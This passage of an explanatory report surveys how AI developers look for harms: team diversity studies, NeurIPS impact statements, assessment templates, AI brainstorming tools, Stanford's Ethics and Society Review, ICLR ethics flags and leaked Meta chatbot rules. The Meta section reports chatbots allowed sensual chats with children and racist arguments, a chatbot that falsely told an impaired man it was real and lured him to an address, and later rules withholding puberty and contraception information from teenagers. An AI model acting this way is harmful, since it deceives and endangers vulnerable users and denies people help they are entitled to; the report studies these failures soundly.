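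An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose that 30% of the sentences in any paper on hate speech are societal, and 5% of those in any paper on grammar, no matter who wrote it. Teams with social scientists write 60% of their papers on hate speech and the rest on grammar, while teams of computer scientists write only 10% on hate speech. The averages are then 20% and 7.5%, almost the real figures, even though having social scientists on a team makes no difference to papers on the same topic.

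When the researchers accounted for each paper's subfield, year, length and team size, the gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 5.6. But they used only four broad subfields. One of these, computational linguistics, includes work on both hate speech and grammar, so the choice of topic could still explain some or all of the remaining gap.

The measure also counts brief mentions of social matters, such as the use of political tweets as data, even if they identify no harm. A claim that a tool could support mental health care counts as much as a warning that it could invade patients' privacy, so a team could score highly by listing only benefits.

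Researchers could separate the effects of team and topic by giving the same project to many teams, adding a social scientist to some of them at random, and comparing the harms each team identified. Markus and colleagues had to work with teams that had formed themselves.

Researchers' demographics are also linked to the topics they study. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, counted prominent authors in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Women made up 34% of the 150 authors he found by searching for fairness, bias and ethics, but 18% of the 600 he found under other topics, such as machine translation. People affected by bias may choose to study it, and students may follow role models into the same area. Tint also suggests that money from large technology companies could draw women towards fairness research, though he says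 this needs more direct study.

If companies follow the same pattern, an overall headcount could mislead them. A company might employ many women but have most of them working on fairness, while the team designing its next product is almost entirely male. A team that is mixed in one characteristic also may not be mixed in another. Only 10% of Tint's fairness authors worked at institutions in Asia, compared with 27% of the other authors.

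### Which differences matter

People who recommend a diverse team can mean different things. De Souza Santos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of diversity. Social diversity, which many writers call demographic, covers characteristics such as gender, age and ethnicity. Informational diversity covers education, knowledge and professional experience, and so includes academic discipline. Value diversity covers beliefs, goals and principles.

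A company that hires for one kind of diversity may get little of the others. Park (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias, Marketplaces, and Diversity Regulation*, surveyed AI professionals in Silicon Valley. Those on teams with more diverse values reported less biased AI, but demographic diversity alone made no significant difference to either the bias or the effort to reduce it. Park calls the results preliminary. They also rely on insiders' reports of bias in their own industry at a single point in time, and professionals who feel free to disagree with colleagues may simply think better of their products.

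Still, the result is plausible, because gender accounted for only a little of the difference in outlook between AI experts and the public in the Pew survey. A company that wants a wider range of views may gain more by hiring people who doubt that its product is a good idea, though such people may not apply.

Demographic differences can matter even when people share the same values. The men and women in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues made different errors about maths scores, but nothing in the results suggests that they disagreed about how companies ought to treat women. Their errors may have differed because they chose different methods or paid attention to different parts of the data, but the published summary does not include an explanation.

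One person can also combine the three kinds. A deaf engineer on a sign-language project belongs to a demographic group, and also knows the language and how people use it. That knowledge probably helped the team most. The same engineer might have had no special insight into the oil and gas models that other teams at the company were building.

This suggests choosing team members to suit the product. For a chatbot that people may come to depend on, it could help to add a psychologist who knows the earlier research on attachment, someone who has been very lonely, and someone who doubts that talking to software is good for people. None of the studies has tested a team like that. Developers also have to decide whose experience is relevant when they choose people for a red team.

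### The costs of mixing

Mixed teams can be harder to work in. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite research that found communication barriers and misunderstandings in multicultural software teams, especially before members had settled into shared habits. In another study they cite, on race and remote pair programming, people felt discomfort and anxiety even when the work turned out well. Research on teams spread across several countries linked demographic diversity to personal conflict and found that gender diversity could increase tension without necessarily improving performance.

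Tension may help a team notice harms. The pairs who reported debating the bank's features may have enjoyed the hour less than those who agreed at once, but they may also have thought harder. Conflict takes time, though, and people who feel uncomfortable may keep a worry to themselves. The company then has the delay and tension of a mixed team but doesn't hear about the possible harm. De Souza Santos and colleagues recommend keeping teams together for longer and training their leaders, so that members can build trust.

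A company can avoid some of the friction by asking people for their judgements separately. Cowgill and colleagues got more accurate predictions by averaging the results of men and women who had each worked alone. A company could likewise ask ten people to write down, before any meeting, which harms they expect from a product and how likely each one is. It could average the probabilities and keep every harm on the list, including those that only one person thought of.

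This would take few resources and could include people from outside the team, but it works best when the company already knows what to ask. The deaf colleagues in Brazil and Portugal did more than answer a question about risks, because they were there while the team was still deciding how the product would work.

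## How developers look for harms while a project is under way

A team with the right people still has to set aside time to look for harms. Of the 20 academic computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed, ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 of the 20 could describe unintended consequences of their own work.

### What researchers do unaided

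When the interviewees did think about consequences, it was usually because they had to write a grant application, a conference's ethics statement, or an application to an institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that protects people who take part in research. Otherwise the subject came up by chance in lab meetings, or after something had gone wrong. One researcher put a prototype online, expecting few visitors. The public tried more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it. Another changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work.

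Several interviewees relied on the institutional review board (IRB) to catch harms to society, although US rules bar these boards from considering such harms. PhD students relied on their supervisors, while some professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students. Relying on supervisors sometimes worked, as when one turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses. But people mostly consulted colleagues in their own lab, who were likely to share their assumptions. One professor had time only for quick "sanity checks" with outsiders.

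A further problem for company researchers is that other people decide what happens to their work. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies. Many believed their research affected society only through products, so they saw little need to look for harms until a product team adopted it. They often did not know when that would happen. One said that non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company kept researchers from finding out.

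Many researchers therefore thought that looking for harms was the product team's job. But product teams had their own deadlines. By the time one researcher had published a paper on the limits of an AI model that describes images, the product team had already built the model into new features to meet a quarterly target.

Some researchers noticed a harm but kept quiet, a problem that better methods for finding harms would not have solved. A junior employee working on face-swapping software had thought about how people under 18 might misuse it but did not raise the concern, explaining, "I don't want to be a buzz killer when my manager is very excited". Another said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from speaking up.

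They could help people who have the wrong idea of what to look for. Twenty-three of the 25 confused preventing harm to society with protecting study participants. A computational biologist and a virtual reality researcher mentioned only deliberate misuse, and the biologist dismissed the danger of biological weapons, saying the government would notice anyone making them. Both thought of possible accidental misuses while working through a draft questionnaire with the interviewers.

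### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include an impact statement, a short text on the work's possible social consequences, good and bad. This was close to a natural experiment, since thousands of researchers had to write statements that most would probably not have written otherwise. But it had no control group, because the requirement applied to every accepted paper.

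*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words. The shortest said only "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

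Longer statements were not necessarily more informative. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and found that they varied greatly in specificity. One team discussed in detail how its method might affect parole decisions. Others named a field where people might use their work but did not explain what would change. Some wrote that a system would become more robust but did not mention anyone who would be safer as a result.

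The statements tended to emphasise benefits, and some mentioned no harms at all. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". This is a crude measure, since an author who promises to prevent harmful errors uses a negative word to describe a benefit. Recurring topics included privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, most of which developers can test for. To find out what the authors missed, someone would have to compare the statements with what later happened. One likely gap is geographical, since 67% of the papers had an author at a North American institution and only three had one at an African institution.

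Authors had little to gain from describing a serious harm, and doing so might alarm a reviewer. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but also that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement. Of the 25 company researchers, 16 told Deng and colleagues that they started thinking about such statements only close to the paper deadline, when it was too late to redesign the research.

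In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put that discussion wherever it fitted in the paper. The new question covered only negative impacts, so they could no longer answer it by describing benefits.

### Filling in an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a longer exercise that can begin before the project does. The team identifies the effects the project might have and decides what to do about them, usually with a template. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes "an abundance" of templates and frameworks. Microsoft requires its product teams to complete an assessment before they launch any feature that uses AI.

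Deng and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft Research, drew on Microsoft's template to make one for researchers. Their first version had five steps: intended uses, people affected, benefits, harms and mitigations (ways of reducing the harms). In the classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams tried existing assessment forms on imaginary products, including a video chatbot that interviewed job candidates. The table below applies the five steps to a similar hiring tool, with invented answers. It divides harms into failures and misuse, and adds severity and approval because a company must settle both before it can act.

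| Step | What most teams would write | What a narrow team may leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Interview applicants by video and rank them for a recruiter | Busy recruiters will read only the top ten names |
| People affected | Employers, recruiters and applicants | Applicants who stammer, use sign language or have no quiet room |
| Benefits | Faster and cheaper hiring | Whether applicants gain anything |
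| Failures | The tool mishears some answers | It mishears some accents far more often than others |
| Misuse | Applicants read out answers written by another AI | An employer uses the videos to guess who is pregnant or ill |
| Severity | A good applicant loses one job | The same applicant loses every job for which employers use the tool |
| Mitigation | Tell applicants that they are talking to an AI | Let anyone have a human interview instead |
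| Approval | A manager signs the form before launch | Who can delay the launch, and when the team will look again |

The people affected are probably the most important entry. Deng and colleagues found that researchers who considered a product's effects often thought only about existing customers and intended users. The customers here are employers, and a team could satisfy all of them while treating some applicants badly.

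A group left out at that step is likely to be left out of later ones too. If nobody lists people who stammer, nobody will test the tool on their speech, estimate how much it disadvantages them or offer them an alternative. The overall results may not reveal the problem. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants stammer, and the tool wrongly rejects 30% of them and 2% of everyone else. Its overall rate of wrongful rejection is 2.28%, barely above the rate for people who don't stammer. A team member who stammers, or has a relative who does, could quickly add the group to the list.

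The researchers who tried the template rarely filled it in from top to bottom. One kept going back and forth between the list of people affected and how those people might misuse the work or be harmed by it. Deng and colleagues recommend letting researchers work this way and return to the template as the project changes. They also recommend giving concrete examples at each step, because the experts they consulted had seen researchers keep repeating commonplace harms.

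Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company tried the finished template for a week on their own projects, then rated its usability and whether it had helped them identify people and impacts. Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse what the interns had written, because that would have revealed unpublished research. The trial therefore could not show whether the interns had found the right harms.

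### Software that suggests harms

AI can also suggest possible harms. According to *RiskLens* (2026), a program called AHA! uses language models to generate examples of how a proposed system might harm different groups of people. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) developed Farsight, which runs inside the software that developers use to write instructions for a language model. Someone drafting instructions for an English-to-French translator, for example, sees a warning symbol. Clicking it brings up news articles about related problems, along with possible uses and harms generated by AI. The developer can then explore and edit a diagram of uses, people and harms. The warning appears while the developer is still deciding what to build, unlike a form completed at the end of a project.

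*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared harms suggested by AI with harms suggested by people. The researchers used an exercise called the Futures Wheel, in which people write down a product, ask what would happen if it came into use, and then ask the same question about each answer. They had six copies of a language model do this for three rounds, giving each copy an attitude such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". They repeated the process 30 times for each of four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want an assisted death with providers. 42 experts and 42 laypeople also did the exercise individually, 36 of them with optional help from AI.

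Other experts then rated the risks without knowing whether people or AI had identified them. They judged 93% of the AI's risks to be systemic, meaning their effects could spread through society or across markets. A panel of seven senior specialists put the figure at about 75%. For people working without AI, it ranged from 12% to 100% across different sets of risks. The raters thought the risks people identified were less original than the AI's, but more likely and more severe.

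Part of the AI's advantage may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. Their instructions to the AI defined "systemic", and the raters also received a definition, so a high score partly reflects how well the AI followed instructions. The two sets of risks also had different expert raters.

Some of the AI's suggestions were too sweeping for a developer to do much with. One risk listed for the griefbot was "Legal and moral frameworks governing personal identity collapse". The senior specialists set some risks aside because they were vague, applied to any AI product or had no plausible link to the product in question. They also added 19 of their own. One was about whether a school or the police would ever hear of it if a child told the toy about being abused, which a toy company could act on before launch.

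Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI help in ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams brainstormed the impacts of either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, further ideas or reports of real incidents.

| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
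|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

Chatbot teams with AI listed 48% more ideas than teams without it, but only 20% more risks. About half of their extra ideas were benefits. Raters who worked in law or AI engineering found these teams' risks slightly more plausible (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56) and slightly more severe. For the kidney system, risks from the two kinds of team scored about the same on both measures, perhaps because the subject requires medical knowledge. These comparisons rest on very few teams, three of each kind for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one talkative team could account for much of the difference.

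Govers and colleagues noticed that people identified more systemic and longer-term risks than the AI did, while the AI's risks mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. Fröhling and colleagues found the opposite, most likely because their AI had instructions to look for systemic effects. The harms that such a tool suggests to a developer will therefore partly reflect the kinds its designers had in mind.

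### Whether longer lists lead to better decisions

None of these experiments established whether longer lists lead to better decisions. Fröhling and colleagues had people rate risks, and Govers and colleagues had them rate risks, benefits and mitigations, but neither group observed a company deciding whether to change, delay or cancel a product. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) also reports on lists. Teams that started from AI-generated risks identified more indirect consequences than teams that started from practitioners' risks.

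Before and after each workshop, Govers and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be using the product or recommending it to a friend or relative. This was the closest the study came to measuring a decision. After adjusting for earlier answers, participants who had discussed the chatbot with AI help scored 2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 for those without it. They were more willing to recommend the product even though their teams had listed more risks. They were also less anxious and more confident in their ability to assess risks.

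This could be reasonable, since they had also thought of more ways to reduce the risks. But the chatbot was imaginary, and nobody had implemented any of the mitigations. One participant became more confident, reasoning that engineers and developers "are trying hard to mitigate potential risks". If a real team reacted this way and the company then omitted the mitigations, the exercise would have reassured people without making anyone safer. Another participant noticed that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, as it often is before a launch.

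Longer lists of warnings also take more time to check. In the invented example of 200 possible harms, only 8 of the team's 46 warnings would come true, so software that doubles the number of warnings helps only if someone has time to sort through them.

Researchers could test decisions directly with an old product whose harms are now well known. They would describe it to teams that had never heard of it, give half the teams the software, and ask every team whether to launch, change or drop the product. They could then compare the decisions with what had happened.

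### Learning from harms that people have reported

Some academics interviewed by Do and colleagues wanted a collection of past mistakes to learn from. Large collections now exist. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists over 17,000 incidents from the news. In the workshops, participants valued reports of real cases, such as romance fraud involving chatbots, because these made the risks more concrete.

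Journalists do not report most of what happens to users, but users often describe it themselves. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and fears about AI. The model selected 575,000 posts, summarised them and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. The researchers built these categories from the posts instead of starting with an existing list. The categories covered the risks that experts had already identified and divided some of them more finely, for example by separating different ways AI can violate privacy.

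Over the 18 months, people wrote increasingly about AI agents that exposed private information, employers who adopted AI before it was ready, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. A developer planning a new companion could learn from the accounts of grief and decide before launch how to close the service down.

The selection was rough. The researchers checked 100 posts by hand, 50 that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Their accuracy figures imply that 15 of the selected posts were not about harm from AI and that one of the rejected posts was. At those rates, about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts would be irrelevant, and the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant ones, although a single post is a very weak basis for that last estimate. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting to remove irrelevant posts.

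The posts also mix actual events with people's fears, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A rise in complaints may mean that a harm is spreading, that more people are using AI, or that a news story has prompted discussion. Developers can use such a rise to decide where to investigate, but not to estimate how many people have been harmed.

Public reports are also of little use for finding harms that people don't know they have suffered. Someone whose AI companion disappears will notice at once and may write about it, but an applicant whom the hiring tool misheard will receive an ordinary rejection email and probably blame the interview.

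## Ethics review of AI projects

Templates and software for finding harms mostly help developers who already want to look for them. An ethics review also reaches developers who don't, because other people judge whether a project has dealt with its problems. American universities have reviewers with real power over research, but under federal rules they should not consider most of what an AI system might do to society.

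### What university boards may consider

Institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect research participants, follow principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. The report was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades. Federal agencies turned the principles into a regulation called the Common Rule.

According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), university officials may not approve a project that one of these boards has refused, though they may stop one that it has approved. The board can also suspend a project after unexpected serious harm to participants.

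The same regulation limits what the board can count as a risk. Under Section 46.111, the board must compare the risks to participants with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. It is therefore meant to credit a project with the value of new knowledge but ignore the harm people may later do with that knowledge.

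If university researchers tested a video hiring tool on 50 volunteers, the university's ethics board would check that the volunteers had consented and that their recordings were secure. It would not ask what would happen to applicants who stammer once employers started using the tool. If the researchers needed no volunteers, the board might not review the project at all. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford University's do not count research on an algorithm, as opposed to human behaviour, as human subjects research.

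In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, the federal advisory committee SACHRP recommends that boards take a wider view and reduce risks to living people who are not participants but whom the research may expose to harm. This could protect a volunteer's flatmate whose voice ends up on a recording. But it is only a recommendation, and it does not repeal the sentence about long-range effects.

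There is a case for keeping the boards' task narrow. SACHRP acknowledges legitimate concerns about "mission creep". Almost any finding could eventually harm somebody, so a board that could veto projects over any possible harm might block a great deal of useful work. Someone else with different powers could examine the wider effects.

### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford set up such a body in 2020, the Ethics and Society Review. Its founders needed some way to make researchers take part, and chose money. Researchers who win a grant from a participating programme do not receive it until they have completed the review, which works as follows:

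1. Researchers attach a statement, usually of about a page, to their grant application. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
2. The funding programme judges the applications on merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, without showing the researchers the score.
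4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply.
5. Those researchers answer the comments, more than once if necessary, and commit to precautions.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the programme, which releases the money. The programme keeps the final decision, so it could fund a project against the panel's advice.

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* allows one to two weeks for the exchange with researchers. An early panel had members from nine departments, including computer science, anthropology, medicine and philosophy.

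The second half of the statement is there because people filling in early versions named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Now they have to say what they will do about the risk. Some also wrote about the safety of participants in their own experiments, which is the university board's job. Deng and colleagues found the same confusion among company researchers.

In a proposal for AI tutors, the researchers wrote that their tools would let teachers do more instead of replacing them. The panel asked what in the design would make that true. It also noted that a system that learns to keep students engaged may do best by concentrating on those who were likely to stay anyway, and so neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity.

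The panel got a weaker commitment from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. In their statement, the researchers recognised that oppressive employers could use the sensors to watch their staff, but they promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which design features would address the risk. The researchers first described how they would protect their data, which would not stop an employer from buying the finished product and using it to watch staff. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, though a company that copied the sensors could ignore the explanation.

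A third team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and aerial data for environmental work. The team wrote that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance, but that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panellists pointed out that the claim about resources was an assumption and suggested gathering evidence, but did not require a reply.

### Did the review change the research?

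Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. The panel required replies from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. It eventually supported every one.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had left out. Researchers most often wrote about whom their data represented (18 proposals), while panellists most often raised harms to particular groups (11 proposals, compared with seven in which the researchers had raised them). Nobody checked which of the new issues were serious, or whether any of these harms later occurred. Still, the panellists had each team's own list in front of them, so this is good evidence that readers from other disciplines add to it.

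The evidence that projects changed is weaker. In a survey of the seed-grant researchers, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University reports a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The published percentages are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents saying this.

Of 16 grantees interviewed, four could name something concrete they had changed, and two of those described major changes. One engineer was thinking of reorganizing a project on buildings and well-being around the question of privacy. Six more expected the review to influence work that had barely begun. Five thought the review had changed nothing, and one said the comments could have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

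All the figures on the review's influence are self-reported. The researchers knew the reviewers hoped they had helped, and some had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, point out that they did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand. There was also no comparison group of grantees who had not gone through the review. A stronger study would compare the original proposals with what the researchers built and check whether they had kept their promises.

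Some of the benefit probably came before any panellist read anything. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. The team would not have done this if the review had been voluntary. All the survey respondents said they would submit to the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a reply said they would do so only if they had to.

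Researchers were less satisfied with the help they got in weighing risks. A medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. An engineer received a list of "have you thought of" questions, most of which the team had already considered. The engineer could not tell how serious the panel thought each issue was. The panellists had scored their level of concern but kept the scores private.

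By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of AI research funding, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from Stanford HAI (2024) and scholars who run the review. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The exclusion of affected communities from the work came up in only 26%. The letter does not report how many projects changed or how many the panel advised against.

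It does describe one team that went well beyond what the process required. The researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the instructions made them realise that someone could use their tool to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

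### Ethics flags at a conference

Most AI research never goes through a review like Stanford's. Its first outside readers are often conference peer reviewers, who see it when it is nearly finished. They can attach an ethics flag to a paper if they think it raises an ethical concern. Unlike the impact statements that NeurIPS once required, a flag comes from someone other than the authors.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, investigated what authors do after their submissions are flagged. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They found flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026. The annual number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

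Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The researchers searched for later versions, which often had new titles or different co-authors, and read each likely pair to confirm that both papers came from the same project. They found 446 resubmissions and compared the part of each original paper that the reviewer had objected to with the same part of the new version.

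| What changed in relation to the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In total, 76 papers (17%) had changes to their methods or procedures. For example, some authors had removed information that identified people or added safety tests.

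Nishi and colleagues' explanation is mostly about timing. By the time a reviewer reads a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments, so changing the method means redoing expensive work. Authors have a reason to be agreeable as long as reviewers can still raise their scores, but the original reviewers have no further say after a rejection. The researchers read the full review histories of 25 cases and found that authors often made partial concessions during the discussion, then left them out of the next version.

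The authors can reasonably hope that the problem won't come up again, because the next reviewers may not notice it. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised it. As an invented example, if each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of spotting a concern, a new panel of four will miss it about 32% of the time.

A paper that raised ethical concerns may have been rejected for other reasons. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave a 6, while those who had flagged no ethical concerns gave a 4 and a 5. An author who wanted that paper accepted elsewhere would do better to address the technical complaints.

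Three of the 25 authors invited agreed to interviews. One said that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a "coin flip". The third accepted several criticisms as fair, but cut the disputed part of the project from the paper and called review "an editorial process". These answers fit the explanation, but three interviews are too few to show how most authors think.

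The 17% needs careful interpretation because some of the other 83% may have had nothing to fix. Six of the 25 projects the researchers studied closely already had suitable practices before the flag. Better wording can also be the right response, for instance if the objection was that the authors had exaggerated what their system could safely do. Some of the 76 may also have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag.

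The count also misses authors who abandoned their projects. Nishi and colleagues could not trace a resubmission for 1,411 of the unsuccessful papers. Most of their authors probably had other reasons to stop, or published something the search did not find. But if flags had persuaded only 5% of them to abandon a harmful project, that would be about 71 projects, almost as many as the 76 that visibly changed. The study also leaves out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes while the conference still had influence over them.

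A comparison with technical criticism would be useful. If authors also change their methods after only 17% of serious technical objections, the weakness lies in peer review generally. That may be the case, as one interviewee's resubmissions were "mostly similar" to the originals apart from extra tables and metrics.

Nishi and colleagues would require authors who resubmit a paper to confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flags. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the concern remained, without telling the other reviewers about the earlier rejection. They also suggest a short ethics submission before the research is carried out, much like Stanford's statement. Disclosure would take much less work than this early submission, but it would still come after the experiments.

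Flags also depend on reviewers noticing a problem. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of computer security and privacy conferences, reports a worry that technically minded reviewers overlook ethics, so some papers never reach the ethics committee. One participant suggested sending the committee a random sample of papers. More than half of the interviewees said that having to write an ethics section helped them reflect on their research, but one conference chair thought the requirement "helps and doesn't help at the same time", and some of the sections were vague.

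### Review inside companies

A company can review a product much earlier than a conference can, and its reviewers can see plans and data that outsiders would not. Microsoft has had an ethics review programme for its researchers since 2013. Bernstein and colleagues, who took it as a model, say it considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. A private company can choose to consider the long-range effects that university boards leave out.

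Microsoft also reviews products, and its *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires teams to report "sensitive uses" to a central office. A use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. A hiring tool would qualify because it affects people's opportunities, and a companion chatbot could qualify because it might cause psychological injury. This rule concentrates attention on a minority of products, but it relies on product teams to recognise that their own systems are sensitive, and a team that has not thought about lonely users may see no reason to report a chatbot.

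For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers said they struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements are difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. Without firm backing from the company, people who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

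Such interviews reveal the obstacles that staff perceive, but companies rarely publish their review decisions, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review stopped a harmful product, improved it or let it through unchanged. Leaked documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, provide a rare account of a review that failed.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules allowed bots to describe a child's attractiveness but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed bots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent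 than white people.

The document recorded approval by legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist. In Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, the Reuters reporter explains that employees and contractors used the document to decide which responses were acceptable when training the models. The rules described responses that nobody needed to correct, rather than ideal ones.

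Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, but it had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to provide the new version.

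If the passages were a mistake, several departments missed it. This can happen in a 200-page document when each reader checks only their own department's part. But the rules on children were explicit and came with worked examples, so it's hard to believe that nobody responsible for them understood what they permitted.

Meta's safety staff had thought about romantic chatbots and minors. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Meta's head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders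 had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

Meta says the attorney general "cherry-picked" these documents. Stone argued that even this selection includes Zuckerberg's instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. One message reports that Zuckerberg held this view, but according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so both accounts of his views are secondhand.

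The messages show that some staff had identified the danger of sexualised chatbots around the time the product came out, so a simple lack of foresight is unlikely to explain the wider problem. However, the messages concern the design of the companions and do not show who approved the passages in the content rules.

Because the rules classified responses to particular prompts, they also missed harms that build up over a conversation. Horwitz tells Hendrix about Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey with cognitive impairment after a stroke. A Meta chatbot flirted with him, assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to visit it, fell on the way and died of his injuries. Meta's products carried a disclaimer about trusting chatbots' statements, but it did little for a confused man whom the chatbot had told otherwise. Reviewers would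 have had to consider what a vulnerable person might do after many messages, each of which could look like harmless flirtation.

Meta's later rules for teenagers, written in response to a scandal about its chatbots saying too much to children, drew different objections. Internal documents obtained for Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) show that by September 2025 Meta had banned its chatbots from discussing sexual acts with users under 18. The chatbots also had to direct teenagers who asked about suicide or eating disorders to sources of help. But the rules also prohibited information that would help someone get an abortion and advice on sexual health, including contraception, consent and puberty, so a teenager's ordinary question about puberty could go unanswered.

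### Timing, independence and power

| Review | When it takes place | Who reviews | What they can withhold |
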